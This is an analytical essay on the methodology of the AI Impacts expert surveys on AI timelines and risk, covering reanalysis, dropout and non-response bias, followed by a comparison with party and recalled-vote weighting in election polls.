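The other half of respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. People consistently give later forecasts when they answer this way, so a change in the balance between the two halves could look like a trend. But the expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12 years in both halves. In 2022, it was 29 years among those who answered in years and 46 among those who answered in probabilities (Grace 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*). In 2023, the figures were 17 and 34.

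### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The HLMI date also depends on how an analyst combines the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that comparing waves requires some step like this, because a question about the next ten years covers different calendar years in each wave.

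Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 timing answers with three changes to the calculation. A gamma distribution usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, so he used more flexible curves that can, though this hardly changed the overall forecast. He took the median of the curves at each year instead of the mean. He also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations because he considered the two questions to be about nearly the same event.

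Merging the two questions involved reweighting the questions rather than the respondents. There were 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, so Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers until both questions had equal influence. Each occupation answer therefore counts about 2.2 times as much as a task answer.

Adamczewski's version reaches a 50% chance in 2073, while the original analysis had 2047 for tasks. The survey answers are the same, yet the 26-year difference is twice the change between waves. Someone who compared his 2073 with the 2060 published for 2022 would conclude that researchers expected HLMI thirteen years later than before, when the like-for-like change was to thirteen years earlier. Adamczewski has very low confidence that taking the median is an improvement.

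Small changes in code and data cleaning can also shift the forecast date. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues attribute the move to 2060 to such changes. That one-year difference is four times the HLMI difference in the venue table.

Adamczewski's reanalysis does not include the 2022 wave, the venue split or the risk questions, so it gives no like-for-like estimate of either trend. Its code is open, and AI Impacts invites others to use it, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Running that code on the 2022 answers, and on the 2023 answers from NeurIPS and ICML authors, would show how much the timeline trend depends on the method, but the risk trend would need a separate calculation.

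### The fall in the risk figures

The five-outcome question about the long-run impact of HLMI had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. The figures below come from AI Impacts, with those for the third wave taken from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Outcome | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
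| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

The share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If both waves were random samples, the margin of error on that fall would be about 4.5 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The median answer stayed at 5%, but the 2022 median would have been 10% if another two or three in every hundred respondents had answered 10% or more.

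The means for "extremely bad" and "extremely good" both fell, the second only slightly, and the three middle outcomes all gained, so respondents did not just become more optimistic. The 2023 mean for "extremely bad" is the same as the 2016 mean. The 2016 and 2022 waves used the same two conferences, so a change of venue can't explain the rise between them. Either concern rose and then fell back, or something about the 2022 sample made its answers unusually high.

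How different would the researchers from the added venues have to be to produce the whole fall? Suppose NeurIPS and ICML authors had not moved at all, so that 48% of them still gave at least 10% in 2023. To bring the total down to 38%, the share among everyone else would have to be

(38 − 0.58 × 48) ÷ 0.42 = 24%

The same calculation for the mean requires the others to average about 2%, while NeurIPS and ICML authors average 14%. Gaps that large seem unlikely between groups whose timelines nearly match. But researchers can agree on when HLMI will arrive and disagree about whether it will be a disaster, so the venue table doesn't rule out a smaller gap. Each ten points of gap between the groups would account for 4.2 points of the fall.

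The questions directly about extinction or disempowerment are little help, because their medians were the same in both waves and few people answered them in 2022.

### Dropout and payment

In 2022, 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey, compared with 2,650 of 2,778 (95%) in 2023. AI Impacts says the survey software appears to count people as finished once they have seen the last question. The counts in Grace and colleagues show roughly where respondents who didn't finish stopped.

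| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replied | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answered a timing question | 711 (96%) | 2,752 (99%) |
| Answered the five-outcome question | 559 (76%) | 2,704 (97%) |
| Finished | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |

Dropout matters much more for the risk trend than for the timeline trend. In both waves, about 90% of respondents gave a usable forecast for either all tasks or all occupations. But 179 of the 2022 respondents never answered the five-outcome question, although it was part of everyone's survey. Grace and colleagues note that over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so skipping was rare, but that figure excludes people who quit before reaching the question.

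The direction of any bias is uncertain. People with little interest in the long-run effects of AI might have left when the questions turned to that subject. If they were also less worried, the 2022 figures overstate the concern among all who replied, and some of the fall in 2023 comes from such people staying to the end. But the people who left may have been busier than the rest and no less worried.

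Dropout is unlikely to account for the whole fall. If all 179 had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023. The 2022 share giving at least 10% would have come down to 38% only if no more than about 12 of the 179 had given such an answer.

Dropout and the new venues together could explain the fall from 48% to 38% without any fall in concern, and the differences required would be much smaller than if only one of them were responsible. Suppose the people who dropped out in 2022 were half as likely as the others to give at least 10%. Counting them would lower the 2022 share from 48% to about 42%. If the NeurIPS and ICML authors stayed at 42% in 2023, the share among authors from the added venues would need to be 32% to produce the observed total of 38%. Nobody has shown that either difference exists, but neither would be remarkable.

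Payment is a likely reason for the higher completion rate. Before the main 2023 survey, the team randomly chose two pilot groups of 1,003 people each and offered $50 to only one of them. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone the same amount. AI Impacts' description of the 2022 wave mentions no payment. This is weak evidence that there was none, because Grace later called the 2022 write-up "terse" in the AI Impacts FAQ. However, the team would have had less reason to test payment in 2023 if it had already been routine.

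Other changes could have affected completion. In 2022, people who had taken part in earlier surveys received a longer questionnaire, and the 2023 team changed the order and flow of the questions.

Payment can also affect who replies. The headline response rate, which includes people who left partway through, fell from 17% to 15%, but the share of everyone contacted who finished the survey rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 13.2% in 2023. Because the pilot assigned the $50 offer at random, it could in principle show whether the money attracted people with different views. Grace and colleagues report no such comparison, and the groups were too small for a precise one. With 150 replies in each group, the margin of error on the difference in the share giving at least 10% would be about 11 percentage points.

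The survey's own data could provide a better test of dropout. About 150 people in 2022 answered a timing question but not the five-outcome question. An analyst could compare their timing forecasts with those of people who answered both. The analyst could then use the forecasts to estimate how likely each respondent was to answer the five-outcome question, and weight the 559 answers to it by the inverse of that probability. This would correct for dropout only as far as timing forecasts predict views on risk. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses to both waves, but neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski reports such an estimate.

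## Who replied to the 2023 survey and who did not

About 15% of the researchers who received an invitation to the 2023 survey replied. The results describe AI researchers in general only if the other 85% would have given similar answers. Nobody knows what they would have said, but other facts about them are public, such as where they work and how often other researchers cite them.

### The audit of non-respondents

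Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They recorded each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year and sector (industry or academia). These entries are best guesses from public data. They used them to compare the two groups but did not reweight the survey's results.

The largest gap was in sector. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, although they made up only about one in ten people in either sample. For citations and region, Grace and colleagues compare a group's response rate with the rate for everyone invited. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of that overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The paper gives no ratio for the year people started their PhD.

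The two kinds of ratio differ because the people invited include those who replied. If k is a group's share of respondents divided by its share of non-respondents, and r is the overall response rate, then

group's response rate ÷ base rate = k ÷ (rk + 1 − r)

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the figure for women is 66% of the base rate, but in the paper the 66% compares respondents with non-respondents. At a response rate of 15%, it converts to 70% of the base rate, and the 61% for industry converts to 65%. The error makes little difference when so few people reply, but at a response rate of 60% the correct figure for women would be 83%.

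Region is similarly ambiguous. The paper gives the 84% figure for "people in Asia", whereas the FAQ gives it for people who did their undergraduate study there. A researcher who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in California would fit the FAQ's description but not the paper's.

The paper reports these ratios without confidence intervals, and some of the intervals are wide. Suppose 59 of the 589 non-respondents were women. A ratio of 66% would then mean about 24 women among the 369 respondents, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 104%, so the gap could be due to chance. The sector gap is less likely to be due to chance. If a quarter of non-respondents worked in industry, the interval for that ratio would run from about 46% to 81%.

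### How these traits relate to the answers

A difference in response rates distorts the results only if the groups also answer differently. Most of the traits had no statistically significant link to forecasts of when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out, and region was the main exception. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for graduates of North American and European universities.

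Correcting for this regional bias would raise the level of concern in the results and make the HLMI forecasts earlier. AI Impacts points out that the bias is the opposite of the one critics usually suspect, which is that worried people are more likely to reply.

Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions and on the "extremely bad" outcome. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, with a median of 12.75% for "extremely good" compared with 10% among academics. Women tended to put less probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

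Whether senior respondents answered differently depends on how seniority is measured. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave an "extremely bad" outcome a chance of 5% or more, almost the same as the 57.8% of all participants. But the figure was 51.4% among people with at least ten years in their current field and 48.0% among those with at least twenty. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect on these answers, which fits the citation figures better than the figures for time in the field. They don't say how many people had at least twenty years in their field, so the 48.0% figure may be partly noise.

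Their finding that citations and time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts is also weak evidence. It comes from comparing quarters of the sample, in groups of 36 to 65 people, which could easily be too small to detect a real difference of several years.

### Why weighting on these traits would change little

The paper doesn't report what share of the people invited worked in industry. If it was 25%, for example, industry researchers responding at 65% of the base rate would make up about 16% of respondents. Their response rate would be 9.7%, compared with 16.8% for academics. Post-stratifying to the list of people invited would give each industry researcher a weight of 1.54 and each academic a weight of 0.89.

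If the share giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe differed by ten points between the sectors, restoring industry to 25% would move the total by

(25% − 16.2%) × 10 points = 0.9 points

The correction is small because it is the product of two fractions, the error in the group's share and the gap in views. It becomes large only when a big group replies much less than others and holds very different views. The next table repeats the calculation for all four traits. Both the shares of people invited and the ten-point gap are assumptions.

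| Group | Response rate relative to base rate | Assumed share of those invited | Resulting share of respondents | Shift from a ten-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 65% | 25% | 16.2% | 0.9 points |
| Women | 70% | 10% | 7.0% | 0.3 points |
| 1,000 or more citations | 69% | 30% | 20.7% | 0.9 points |
| Asia | 84% | 45% | 37.8% | 0.7 points |

The four corrections would add up to less than three points even if they all went in the same direction and the groups didn't overlap. Some of the real gaps also look smaller. With the same assumed 30%, the published citation figures imply a correction of about 0.1 points to the share giving at least 5%.

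The correction to the HLMI date is small too. Of the 1,609 people in the paper's regional comparison of HLMI forecasts, 624 (39%) had an undergraduate degree from Asia. If the 84% applies to them, they were about 46% of those invited. Restoring that share would bring the date forward by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or about ten months. This is approximate because the published date comes from averaging whole forecast curves.

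A correction would probably leave the medians unchanged. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. A correction would have to lower the first figure by about eight points to push the median below 5%, or raise the second by twelve points to lift the median to 10%.

These imbalances affect a trend only if they change between waves. Even if industry researchers had replied as readily as academics in 2022 and at the audited rate in 2023, the illustrative ten-point gap would alter the trend by only 0.9 points, whereas the share giving at least 10% fell by ten points between those waves.

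### When opinions affect who replies

Weighting by sector or region cannot correct for people deciding whether to reply because of what they think about AI risk. The standard term for this is non-ignorable non-response, which *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) defines as a case where the variable of interest is a cause of the response behaviour.

The size of the bias follows from a formula that Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020), derives by giving every member of the population some probability of replying:

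bias ≈ covariance of reply probability and answer ÷ mean reply probability

The covariance measures how far people's answers and their probability of replying vary together. It is positive if people with higher answers tend to be more likely to reply. It is zero, and the bias disappears, if everyone is equally likely to reply or if the probability of replying is unrelated to the answer.

Suppose worried researchers, meaning those who would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, are three times as likely to reply as others. Out of 1,000 people invited, 182 are worried and 33% of them reply, which gives 60 replies. Of the other 818, 11% reply, which gives 90. The overall response rate is 15%, as in 2023, but 60 of the 150 respondents are worried, so the survey estimate is 40% when the true figure is 18%. In the formula, the covariance is 0.182 × 0.818 × (0.33 − 0.11) = 0.033, and dividing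 it by the response rate of 0.15 gives the same bias of 22 points.

The odds of being worried are the share of researchers who are worried divided by the share who aren't. The observed odds equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the worried researchers' reply rate to that of the others.

| Reply rate of worried researchers ÷ reply rate of others | True share if the survey finds 40% | Survey finding if the true share is 40% |
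|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% | 31% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 35% | 45.5% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 57% |
| 3 | 18% | 67% |

A small change in the ratio of worried researchers' response rate to that of other researchers can create a false trend. If 40% of researchers are worried at both waves and the ratio rises from 1 to 1.25, the survey reports an increase from 40% to 45.5%. At an overall response rate of 15%, this would mean that 17.0% of worried researchers and 13.6% of the others replied in the second wave. The survey team couldn't detect this gap because it doesn't know the opinions of people who never reply.

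If opinion did not change, the actual fall from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023 would require a larger drift in who replied. Worried researchers would have to have been 1.5 times as likely as others to reply in 2022, and equally likely in 2023. There is no direct evidence of this shift, but payment could have caused it if it was new in 2023. Tourangeau, in *Science and survey management*, notes that larger incentives may help recruit people who aren't interested in a survey's topic.

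A constant ratio preserves the direction of a trend but can change its size. With a ratio of 3 at both waves, a true rise from 18% to 25% would appear as a rise from 40% to 50%. The odds increase by about half in both cases, so an analyst who believes the ratio is constant could compare odds instead of percentages.

A falling response rate can create a false trend if the people who stop replying hold different views from those who continue. If everyone simply becomes half as likely to reply, the covariance between response probability and views halves, and so does the mean response probability. The bias is the ratio of the two, so it stays the same and creates no false trend.

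### The dispute over the response rate

When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a frequent topic, one commenter argued that a response rate of 15% made them hard to trust. The commenter wrote that many AI researchers aren't worried about AI and may never have opened the survey. For comparison, the commenter cited the standards of medical journals, which are response rates above 60% at JAMA and above 65% at the BMJ.

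AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that a 15% response rate is typical or high for a survey of this kind. It cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons are evidence against the charge that the team ran the survey badly, but they don't show that the results are unbiased, because other surveys with low response rates could be biased too.

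A low response rate leaves more room for error. If 15% of those invited reply and 40% of them are worried, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply are worried. At the 60% response rate that JAMA asks for, the range would still be 24% to 64%.

Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Issues Facing the Field* that non-response rates are poor indicators of non-response error. Tourangeau describes a reanalysis, carried out with Brick, of about 950 estimates of non-response bias from 57 studies. Lower response rates went with larger bias, but the correlation for individual estimates was only −0.19, so response rates accounted for less than 4% of the variation in bias. The correlation between a study's response rate and its average bias was stronger, at −0.40, when studies with more estimates were given more weight.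 A low response rate is therefore a reason to be suspicious of a survey as a whole, but a poor guide to the error in any one estimate. The National Academies also warn that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people to respond may increase the bias of some estimates.

The more useful part of AI Impacts' defence is that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Recipients who didn't know the survey asked about extinction couldn't have declined for that reason. However, the emails named some of the researchers and their affiliations and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, so an interested recipient could have found out more.

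The 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering could see at most three pages before the software required an answer. Only the third page mentioned extinction. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%. Even if none of the 492 would have done so, including them would lower that share only to about 32%.

Payment gives people a reason to take part that has little to do with their views on AI, as another commenter on the forum pointed out. The commenter added that money might especially attract academics and junior researchers. The audit's findings on sector and citations are consistent with this, but they don't show that payment caused those differences.

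The last part of the defence is that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts reasons that if unconcerned researchers were avoiding questions about extinction, many would also have quit on reaching them. That is fair evidence against a strong aversion, but someone partway through a survey that pays $50 has a reason to finish it whatever they think of the questions. The five-outcome question got answers from 100% of those who saw it partly because the software didn't allow anyone to skip it. Estimating a trend also requires both waves, and the argument is much weaker for 2022, when 27% of respondents didn't finish.

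The second commenter thought a threefold difference in reply rates was implausible for a survey with such a vague invitation. Reply rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of around 1.5 at most, and the commenter thought this was a reasonable guess for differences by opinion too, so a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. This range seems sensible for a single wave, but it is less reassuring for a trend, because a ratio that moved from one end of the range to the other between waves could create a false change of twenty points.

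A third commenter asked for an attempt to correct the results by weighting, but expected that weighting by the traits in the audit would change them only slightly. The illustrative calculations above support that expectation. They also show why such weighting would not settle the argument, which is mainly about opinions.

### Measuring selection on opinion

The first commenter proposed inviting about 4,000 people at random and offering them more money, such as $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. The commenter doubted that result. In the FAQ, Grace nevertheless lists paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect as one way the team could measure the remaining bias.

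Random assignment makes such a trial informative. In an invented example, a team invites 1,000 people without payment and 100 reply, of whom 45 are worried. It offers another 1,000 people $50 and 150 reply, of whom 60 are worried. Because chance decided who got the offer, the extra 50 replies must come from people who take part only when paid. Of those 50 more reluctant respondents, 15, or 30%, are worried, compared with 45% of those who reply without payment.

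*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) generalizes this idea. It ranks people by how averse they are to responding and treats the average answer as a function of that rank. If the average is the same at every rank, there is no selection on opinion, and comparing estimates for two groups at different ranks is enough to test this. In the invented example, the figures of 45% and 30% suggest that reluctant people worry less, although samples this small would leave a wide margin of error.

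Extending this to the people who never reply takes a further assumption. A straight line through the two invented figures would reach zero once 27.5% of the list had replied, then imply a negative share of worried people. The line can't be right for the whole list, and the data don't show where it bends. ESPAI's reminders can't supply that information on their own, because everyone who hasn't yet replied gets them and time also passes between requests.

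Another approach is to look for signs of reluctance among the people who replied. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) uses data from the American National Election Studies, in which respondents rated the interview on a seven-level scale. The model treats that rating as a proxy for willingness to respond and estimates how strongly willingness correlates with each answer. For one question, the estimated correlation was about 0.14, and the correction shifted the answers modestly towards the view that things had "gotten worse". An AI survey could easily add a similar question. The correction would then depend on whether a low rating from a participant reflects an attitude like that of someone who refused.

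### The survey's growing fame

Growing awareness of ESPAI could alone change the ratio of reply rates. The paper on the 2016 wave was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts, and later waves also drew wide attention. Researchers who have read about the results or taken the survey before can more easily guess its topic from a vague invitation.

The survey's fame could raise or lower the ratio. Grace writes that people who work on AI safety often know about the survey and are keen to take part, and that a handful wrote to check that colleagues had received an invitation. Others declined on principle. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 people used it, and two mentioned wanting to prevent what they expected such research to lead to: advocacy for slowing AI, and attention to long-term risks instead of systemic problems.

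Grace suggests that such objections could account for about 10% of non-respondents but thinks this unlikely. If they did, and none of the objectors were worried, a reported 40% would correspond to a true figure of about 37%, assuming that other people's views didn't affect whether they replied. Twelve volunteers can't establish the proportion, since even in a random sample, two out of 12 is compatible with anything from about 2% to 48%.

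AI Impacts offers some evidence that recognising the names on an invitation has little effect on whether people reply. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its concern about AI risk. Response rates did not differ systematically. She calls this exercise informal because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. It also measured only how many people replied, so it could have missed a change in who replied, such as more worried researchers and fewer unworried ones.

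AI Impacts also notes that the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2016, when few people had heard of the project, and 2023. But a median of round numbers is too coarse to detect this kind of drift. Starting from the 2023 answers, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.25 would increase the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 43% but leave the median at 5%. The addition of four venues in 2023 probably reduced the proportion of invitees who had seen the survey before. The 2024 wave used the same six venues, so no new venues reduced that proportion.

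## Weighting on party identification in election polls

In election polls too, people's opinions can affect whether they reply, so some pollsters weight on the party that respondents say they identify with. Because party identification is closely tied to how people vote, weighting on it can correct errors that weighting by age or education misses. But party identification is a self-description, and people sometimes change it.

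### Why pollsters disagree

Suppose that everyone in a country identifies with party A or party B, and that 90% of A's identifiers and 10% of B's support A's candidate. A September poll finds equal numbers of each party's identifiers and puts the candidate at 50%. The candidate then does badly in a debate. In the October poll, only 45% of respondents identify with A, and the candidate's support is 0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 10 = 46%. If the pollster post-stratifies October's respondents to half A and half B, the estimate returns to 50%.

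Two different explanations would produce the same October answers. If the debate discouraged A's supporters and made them less willing to answer a poll, 50% is correct and weighting has removed a false swing. If one in ten of A's identifiers now identifies with B and votes like B's other identifiers, 46% is correct and weighting has removed a real swing.

The polling company Gallup argues against weighting on party. The US Census Bureau provides figures for age, education and race, but no official source provides them for party identification. States have different rules for registering with a party, some have no party registration, and exit polls are surveys with errors of their own. Gallup adds that party identification seems to vary over short periods, as other political attitudes do, so there may be no stable figure to match. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing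 Voter*, accept that weighting on party is controversial, but think that weighting only on demographics should be equally controversial.

Their example is the 2012 US presidential election between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. In mid-September, a Pew Research Center poll had Obama ahead by 51% to 42% among registered voters. Just after the first debate, on 3 October, Pew had the candidates tied at 46%. But the share of respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, and the share who recalled voting for his opponent, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. Since nobody's 2008 vote could have changed, either different kinds of people were answering or some people had changed their account of how they voted. Pew's data couldn't show which, because it had interviewed different people each time.

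### The Xbox study

To find out, Gelman and colleagues used a panel, offering a short daily survey on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the campaign. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. The first time people took part, they gave their demographic details, party identification, ideology and 2008 vote. The analysis of the debate uses the 83,283 people who had answered at least once before it. They gave about four interviews each.

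The panel was very unrepresentative. Men made up 93% of it, and 66% of its members were under 30. In the 2008 exit poll, the figures were 47% and 18%. The researchers corrected for this with multilevel regression and post-stratification. They divided the electorate into 6,528 cells, one for each combination of sex, race, age group, education and state. With about 7,500 respondents a day, many cells would have been empty or nearly empty, so the researchers estimated support in each cell with a regression model instead of taking the cell's own average. The version with political traits has the form

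Pr(Obama, if Obama or Romney) = logit⁻¹(β + age + sex + race + education + state + 2008 vote + party + ideology)

Each word in the brackets stands for a number that raises or lowers the chance of supporting Obama, and logit⁻¹ converts the sum of these numbers into a probability. The "multilevel" part makes estimates for categories with few respondents, such as small states, less noisy by pulling them towards the average. A similar model estimates the chance that someone supports either candidate. Finally, the researchers weighted each cell by its share of the 2008 electorate in the exit poll. The three political traits, with three categories each, raise the number of cells to 176,256.

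When the researchers adjusted for demographics alone, Obama's share of the two-party vote fell by six points in the four days after the debate, and Romney took a small lead, much as in the media polls. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, the fall shrank to between two and three points and Obama led throughout. At least half of the apparent swing therefore came from a change in who was answering. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to take part for about two weeks after the debate, but had returned by the third debate. Because the researchers added the three political traits together, these figures don't show how much adjusting for party identification alone would have reduced the fall.

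The panel also let the researchers look for people who had changed their minds. Among 12,425 people who answered both in the week before the debate and in the week after, they estimate, after adjustment, that 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney and 0.2% switched the other way. About 3% changed their answer in some way, most often from Obama to "other", which included undecided voters. These estimates could miss some changes, because people who stopped answering after the debate could have changed their minds more often.

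A panel with much less dropout supports the same conclusion. The research organisation RAND paid 3,666 people two dollars per interview and got a response rate of about 80%, which left less room for discouraged Democrats to go missing from the results. After the debate, Obama's share fell to a low of 51% in the RAND panel, while it dropped from 55% to 48% in Pew's polls, which typically had response rates below 10%.

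People too discouraged to answer a survey might also be too discouraged to vote, in which case the unadjusted polls could have predicted the result well even though they misjudged changes in preference. Gelman and colleagues call this speculative. The shortage of Democrats in the panel was brief, and Democrats made up between 37% and 39% of voters in every presidential election from 1984 to 2012.

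A late-stage presidential campaign is also an unusually favourable case for this kind of weighting, because voters know the candidates well and party closely predicts the vote. Replying to a critic on the politics site Good Authority, the researchers agree that large swings in opinion occur in other settings.

### Keeping real changes while removing false ones

The Xbox study weighted on the party that people gave when they joined, which avoided the main objection to party weighting. Someone who joined as a Democrat in September and became a Republican in October still counted as a Democrat for weighting, so a change of vote would show up in the results. The choice of benchmark affects the trend less than the level. Weighting to the 2012 exit poll instead of the 2008 one gave similar results, because the swings were similar within each party group.

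The researchers also repeated the analysis without the earlier measurement of party identification, using only each person's first interview, which recorded party and voting intention together. The trend was almost the same, which suggests that party identification changed little during the autumn of 2012. This doesn't make weighting on current party safe in general. As they point out, if people always changed party when they changed their vote, the weighted estimates would show no change however much opinion moved.

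Pew measures the current distribution of party identification with a separate, higher-quality survey each year. According to Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*, people can answer this reference survey online, on paper or by phone, and its response rate is relatively high. Pew then weights its main panel of about 10,000 adults to the reference survey's party figures. Annual updates let the target follow changes in party identification, but weighting to last year's figures can hide a more recent shift. Any error in the reference survey also carries over to the weighted panel results. Pew's polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2024 despite the party adjustment.

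When no reference survey exists, an analyst can estimate party shares from the polls themselves by assuming that they change slowly. Reilly, Gelman and Katz, in *Poststratification Without Population Level Information on the Poststratifying Variable*, did this in 2001 with 171 weeks of ratings of President Clinton. Each week had only about 40 to 60 respondents. Their model has two parts:

observed share this week = true share this week + sampling noise

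true share this week = true share last week + a small random change

The model treats most of a sudden jump as noise. Suppose that each week's poll has 50 respondents, about half of them Democrats, and that the true share typically moves by one point a week. The best estimate made by working forward through the weeks moves about 13% of the way from last week's estimate to this week's observed share. A ten-point excess of Democrats in one poll would therefore raise the estimate by only 1.3 points, and post-stratifying to that estimate would remove most of the excess.

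Reilly and colleagues found that this made the weekly approval estimates 1.19 times as efficient on average, equivalent to adding more than 1,600 interviews to the 8,462 they had. But they used it only to gain precision, because it can't correct a bias present in every poll. A lasting change in who replies would also bias the estimates. In the invented example, if the ten-point excess continued for ten weeks, the model's estimate would include most of the false change, rising by 7.6 points. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post on the same problem, also warns that non-response can make population shares estimated from a survey's own respondents unreliable.

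### Recalled past vote

Many pollsters now weight on how people say they voted at the last election. The official count provides an exact benchmark, but people's reports of their past vote can change even though the vote itself can't. Split Ticket's *2024 Showed The Value Of Polling* (2024) describes two common errors: some people claim to have voted for the winner, and others name the candidate they plan to support now. In *A question for Nate Cohn at the New York Times*, on Gelman's blog, a reply signed "Nate" says that respondents to polls before the 2004 election favoured George W. Bush by seven points when they recalled their 2000 vote. Bush had lost the popular vote in 2000.

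A commenter in the same discussion shows the effect with five voters. Three voted for party 1 last time and two for party 2, and all five plan to vote the same way again. One of party 2's voters wrongly claims to have voted for party 1. An unweighted poll correctly puts party 1 at 60%. Weighting by reported past vote makes the four people who claim to have voted for party 1 count as 60% of the electorate, although only three of them support it now. The one person who reports voting for party 2 counts as 40%. Party 1's estimated support becomes 0.6 × ¾ + 0.4 × 0 = 45%, a false loss of 15 points for the previous winner.

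Weighting on recalled vote can still reduce error when some respondents misreport their vote, if the sample is skewed enough to begin with. Nishimura (2025) simulates this trade-off in *How Much Measurement Error in Recalled Vote Can Offset Nonresponse Error Reductions*. As an invented example, suppose the last election was almost exactly even, everyone will vote the same way again, and the narrow winner's voters make up 55% of respondents. The unweighted poll overstates the winner's party by five points. If 10% of the loser's voters say they voted for the winner, the weighted poll understates the winner's party by 3.8 points. If about 14% do, it understates the party by five points, so the error is as large as it was without weighting.

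Weighting on recalled vote had a poor record before 2024. Scientific American's *Why Election Polling Has Become Less Reliable* cites a New York Times finding that it would have made polls less accurate in every election since 2004. The article also describes how the method could fail even if respondents remembered their votes accurately. People who voted for Trump in 2020 but had since tired of him might not answer polls, so the Trump voters who did answer would be more loyal to him than Trump voters as a whole.

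Political Wire's *Polling Decision Leads to Two Distinct Stories of Election* (2024) quotes the New York Times analyst Nate Cohn, who wrote in October 2024 that the choice of whether to weight on recalled vote had produced "two parallel universes of political polling". One group of polls resembled the 2022 midterm results and the other repeated the 2020 presidential result. The Times/Siena College polls did not weight on recalled vote. According to figures in the discussion on Gelman's blog, doing so would have turned a four-point lead for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania into a one-point lead for Trump. The change favoured Trump by two to five points in five of the six states listed, and favoured Harris by two points in Arizona.

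*An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), written for the US polling profession's main association, is the most thorough review of how these methods performed. It weighted the raw answers from a set of polls in several ways. With demographic weights, the polls overstated the Democrats by 5.5 points on average. Adding 2020 vote reduced this to 3.4 points. Some polls hadn't recorded 2020 vote, so they are only in the first average, but excluding them lowers it only to 5.1 points.

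The benefit was less clear in published polls. Some companies that ignored past vote were about as accurate as those that used it. Polls weighted on party identification had slightly smaller errors, though Pasek and colleagues can't rule out that the companies using it did other things better. They also warn that weighting to the 2020 result can make a new poll resemble the 2020 electorate too closely. People who voted in 2024 but not in 2020 leaned Republican, and the polls underestimated their numbers.

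Pew began weighting on 2024 vote in June 2025. It asks most panel members how they voted immediately after an election, before they have had much time to forget, and uses official records to check whether they voted. The change moved Pew's estimates by less than half a point on average, partly because the panel was already weighted on party. Pew thinks past-vote weighting works better than it used to because polls have under-represented Trump's supporters in three presidential elections in a row. This kind of correction is more reliable when the same group is under-represented each time.

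Pew can separate a change in opinion from a change in who replies because it has an official result to match and earlier answers from the same people. A pollster with neither has to assume how much party identification itself has changed. The same applies to self-descriptions in surveys of AI researchers.

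## Prior thought about AI risk as a weighting variable

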